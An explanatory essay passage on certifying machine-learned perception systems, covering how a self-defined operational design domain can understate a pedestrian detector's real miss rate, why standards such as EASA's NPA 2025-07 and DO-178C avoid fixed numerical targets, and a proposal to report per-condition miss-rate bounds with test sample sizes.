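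The second criticism is that developers write the ODD themselves, and both completeness and the safety claim are defined relative to it. In an invented example, 10% of the pedestrians a car meets are on unlit streets, where its detector misses 25%, and it misses 1% of all others. If the manufacturer excludes unlit streets from the ODD, the data cover the ODD fully and the miss rate inside it is 1%, with no change to the images or the detector. If the car still drives on unlit streets with the detector running, its real miss rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 25% = 3.4%.

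There is also little guidance on how to write an ODD. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (Werner, 2025) points out that EASA specifies properties the ODD should have but gives developers no format or method for defining it. Two applicants with the same camera could therefore submit ODDs that nobody can compare.

### Why standards avoid fixed numbers

Standard-setters have good reasons not to set one numerical requirement for every system. A 7% miss rate per image may be tolerable for an emergency brake that gets 19 chances to see a pedestrian, but unacceptable for a system that gets only one. EASA therefore asks for evidence in proportion to the risk and to how much people rely on the system. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the regulatory team of the training company CAE describes NPA 2025-07 as high-level requirements, independent of technology, that should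 work for all areas of aviation. Developers could also easily meet a fixed image count with near-duplicates, as Qualcomm's 10,000 images show.

DO-178C, aviation's standard for conventional software, requires more rigorous development and checking the more dangerous a failure would be, but it sets no failure rate for code. It has served aviation well. However, it relies on tracing requirements to lines of code, and as Jahn's slides point out, people can't directly trace a machine-learned design to its intended function. Evidence of an orderly process therefore proves less about a neural network than about ordinary code, so the FAA is justified in demanding measurements on the deployed model.

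The reply to the second criticism is that an ODD also creates obligations. A manufacturer who excludes unlit streets has to keep the car from relying on the detector there, and under ISO 34503 the car should detect when it is about to leave its ODD. This reply is convincing where someone tests the exclusion. For the detector in the example, a reviewer could ask for the share of driving on unlit streets and the results of tests where the street lighting ends. If the car continues at 70 km/h past that point, the 3.4% is the relevant figure.

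Standards could also require developers to state the highest acceptable miss rate for each condition, derive it from a tolerable crash rate, and report how many independent drives or people the test included. Each company could still choose a limit that suited its system, but a reviewer would see that a bound on the miss rate for rainy nights was based on 45 pedestrians, or that the claim about unfamiliar people was based on three.
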